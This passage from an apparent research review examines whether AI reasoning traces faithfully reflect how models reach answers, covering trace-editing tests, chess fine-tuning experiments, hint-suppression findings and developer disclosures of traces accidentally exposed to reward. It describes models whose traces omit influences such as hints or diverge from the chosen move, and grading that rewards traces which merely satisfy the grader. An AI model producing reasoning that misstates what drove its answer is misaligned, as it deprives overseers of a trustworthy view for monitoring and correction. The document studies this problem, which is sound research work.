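Even with these controls, an unchanged answer doesn't prove that the model ignored its trace. If a tester changes 28 to 27 in the sum of primes, the model may be following the addition closely enough to notice the mistake, write 41 as the next total and still reach 77. *RFEval* (2026), a benchmark that intervenes in traces, calls such unannounced repairs silent corrections. They are more likely on tasks where a model has to fix any local error before it can reach a conclusion. A trace with a silent correction is still unfaithful, because it omits the step that fixed the error.

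A changed answer is ambiguous too, because an edited trace is text that the model would not have written. In a pilot test, Wang and Reid checked whether models would have started a trace the way a wordier rewrite of it did. The models rejected the first token of all 335 rewrites, even when the same model had written the rewrite under a different prompt. Some of the damage in these experiments may therefore come from unfamiliar text rather than the particular error.

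### When the answer needs the trace

Answers seem to depend more on the trace when a model can't solve the problem without it. Garcia built 60 problems on which models did poorly when they saw only the question. The early steps of each solution extract and name quantities, the later steps calculate with those names, and no line states the answer. Damaging the first third of these solutions lowered accuracy by 77 points. The set is small and Garcia designed it to make the early steps necessary, but it shows that models use such steps when the solution doesn't state the answer.

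Earlier results fit this pattern. In the long multiplication experiments, changing a carry in the trace usually changed the product. In the study of artificial word problems, a model trained on irrelevant traces could still solve short problems but failed on long ones. Hu and colleagues also describe work by Bogdan and colleagues, who found that the sentences in a trace that most influence the final answer are mainly those that set out a plan or deal with uncertainty. Even a trace that affects the answer may therefore contain a lot of text that has no effect on it.

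In hint tests, unlike in long calculations, the model is given a ready-made answer that it can use without writing out any steps. A model can therefore show low faithfulness on hinted questions and still depend strongly on its written reasoning in long calculations, so neither result is a good guide to the other.

Even when a model needs the trace to reach its answer, the trace may not be fully faithful. The model may have to write out its calculations and still leave out why it chose one method over another. If a hint suggested the method, every number in the trace could matter to the answer even though the trace did not mention the hint.

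### Single moves and lines of moves

The data used for SFT can affect whether traces stay connected to answers during later reinforcement learning. The best evidence comes from chess. In *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, an ICML paper, Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on two kinds of data. One gave only the best move in a position. The other gave a line of four to six half-moves (one player's turn each), followed by how much the line would change a chess engine's evaluation. Neither contained reasoning in words, so the team mixed in smaller amounts of other data, including ordinary traces.

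They then trained each model by reinforcement learning on chess tasks, with rewards that depended on the answers. gpt-oss-120b scored the traces from 1 to 10 for effectiveness, efficiency and faithfulness, where faithfulness meant that the final answer agreed with the trace. The table gives the average of the three scores, along with other results from the largest runs.

| Measure | Single moves | Lines of moves | Single moves, then lines |
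|---|---|---|---|
| Legal answers after reinforcement learning | 98% | 93% | 98% |
| Average rank of the legal moves played (0 is worst, 1 is best) | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Legal share of moves mentioned in traces, before and after | 48%, 83% | 48%, 88% | 47%, 90% |
| Reasoning score, before and after | 5.0, 2.2 | 4.9, 5.1 | 5.1, 4.8 |

The model trained on single moves played well, but its reasoning score fell by more than half. In one example, the trace covers moving the king to f2 and making better use of the rooks. An empty thinking block follows, and then the model plays b2 to b3, a move that does not appear in the trace. The model trained on lines of play kept its reasoning score, and training on both kinds of data gave the best play with little loss in reasoning quality.

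Dionisopoulos and colleagues suggest that SFT on single moves makes a model good at choosing moves internally but leaves it with little ability to reason about them in words. Reinforcement learning can then improve the internal choice without a matching improvement in the trace. Training on a line of moves may instead teach the model how a position develops, which it can use in its trace. This explanation is plausible, and it matches the earlier chess experiment in which a model rewarded only for its answers often contradicted the win rates it had written.

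The result is less clear-cut in the smaller runs, which used a quarter of the SFT data and half as many problems for reinforcement learning. In those runs, the reasoning score fell from 4.7 to 2.4 with single moves and from 4.7 to 3.1 with lines. Without the other data mixed in, it fell to 2.1 with single moves and 2.4 with lines. So lines of moves did little to prevent this drop until the team used more of them. The study also covers only one starting model, and the judge's faithfulness scores matched human ratings imperfectly, with correlations of 0.68 and 0.43 with the scores of two raters, both co-authors of the paper.

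Disagreement between the trace and the answer is also more informative than agreement. A move that contradicts the trace almost certainly did not come from it. But a model could choose a move first and then write a trace that supports it, and this trace would score high on agreement.

Studies outside chess also find that reinforcement learning does not reliably improve faithfulness. *RFEval* compared versions of MiMo-7B and Olmo-3-7B from different training stages and found that reinforcement learning can reduce faithfulness. Accuracy was neither necessary nor sufficient for faithfulness. *FaithRL* (2026) reports that ordinary GRPO did not meaningfully raise the share of steps that the paper's checker accepted as faithful, though checking individual steps comes closer to measuring validity than faithfulness.

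### Readable traces

Reinforcement learning on outcomes does not reward readability either, as R1-Zero's mixed-language traces showed. According to Hu and colleagues, starting with SFT fixed this. Both SFT and DeepSeek's reward for keeping to one language make a trace easier to follow without making it a more accurate account of how the model reached its answer.

After reinforcement learning, the chess model trained on single moves mentioned far fewer illegal moves in its traces, although nothing rewarded it for this. The traces described the board more accurately but had less to do with the move the model chose.

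People who see only the final answer learn even less about how the model reached it. Young searched for words related to the hints and found them in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of final answers. For gpt-oss-120b, the shares were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young interprets the gap as models suppressing what they had recognised. A simpler explanation is that multiple-choice questions call for short answers, and nobody asked the models to list their influences.

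### What developers disclose about grading traces

When a reward depends on the reasoning trace, training favours traces that satisfy the grader, whether or not they report what led to the answer. So whether the developer graded the model's traces, even by accident, matters for any faithfulness result.

Anthropic has disclosed several such accidents, which Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* summarises. The largest, reported in Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), was a technical error that exposed about 8% of traces to the reward function. The same error also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The Opus 4.6 system card had already reported a separate error that exposed traces in far fewer episodes, mostly near the end of training.

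The problem continued in later models. According to a news item on the brokerage site Webull, Anthropic estimated in August 2026 that traces had leaked into reward calculations in at least 2.7% of training episodes for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company said that new controls should bring this below 0.1%. These percentages only measure how often a grader could have taken the trace into account. Measuring how much the exposure changed what the models write would require a comparison with the same training run without the error.
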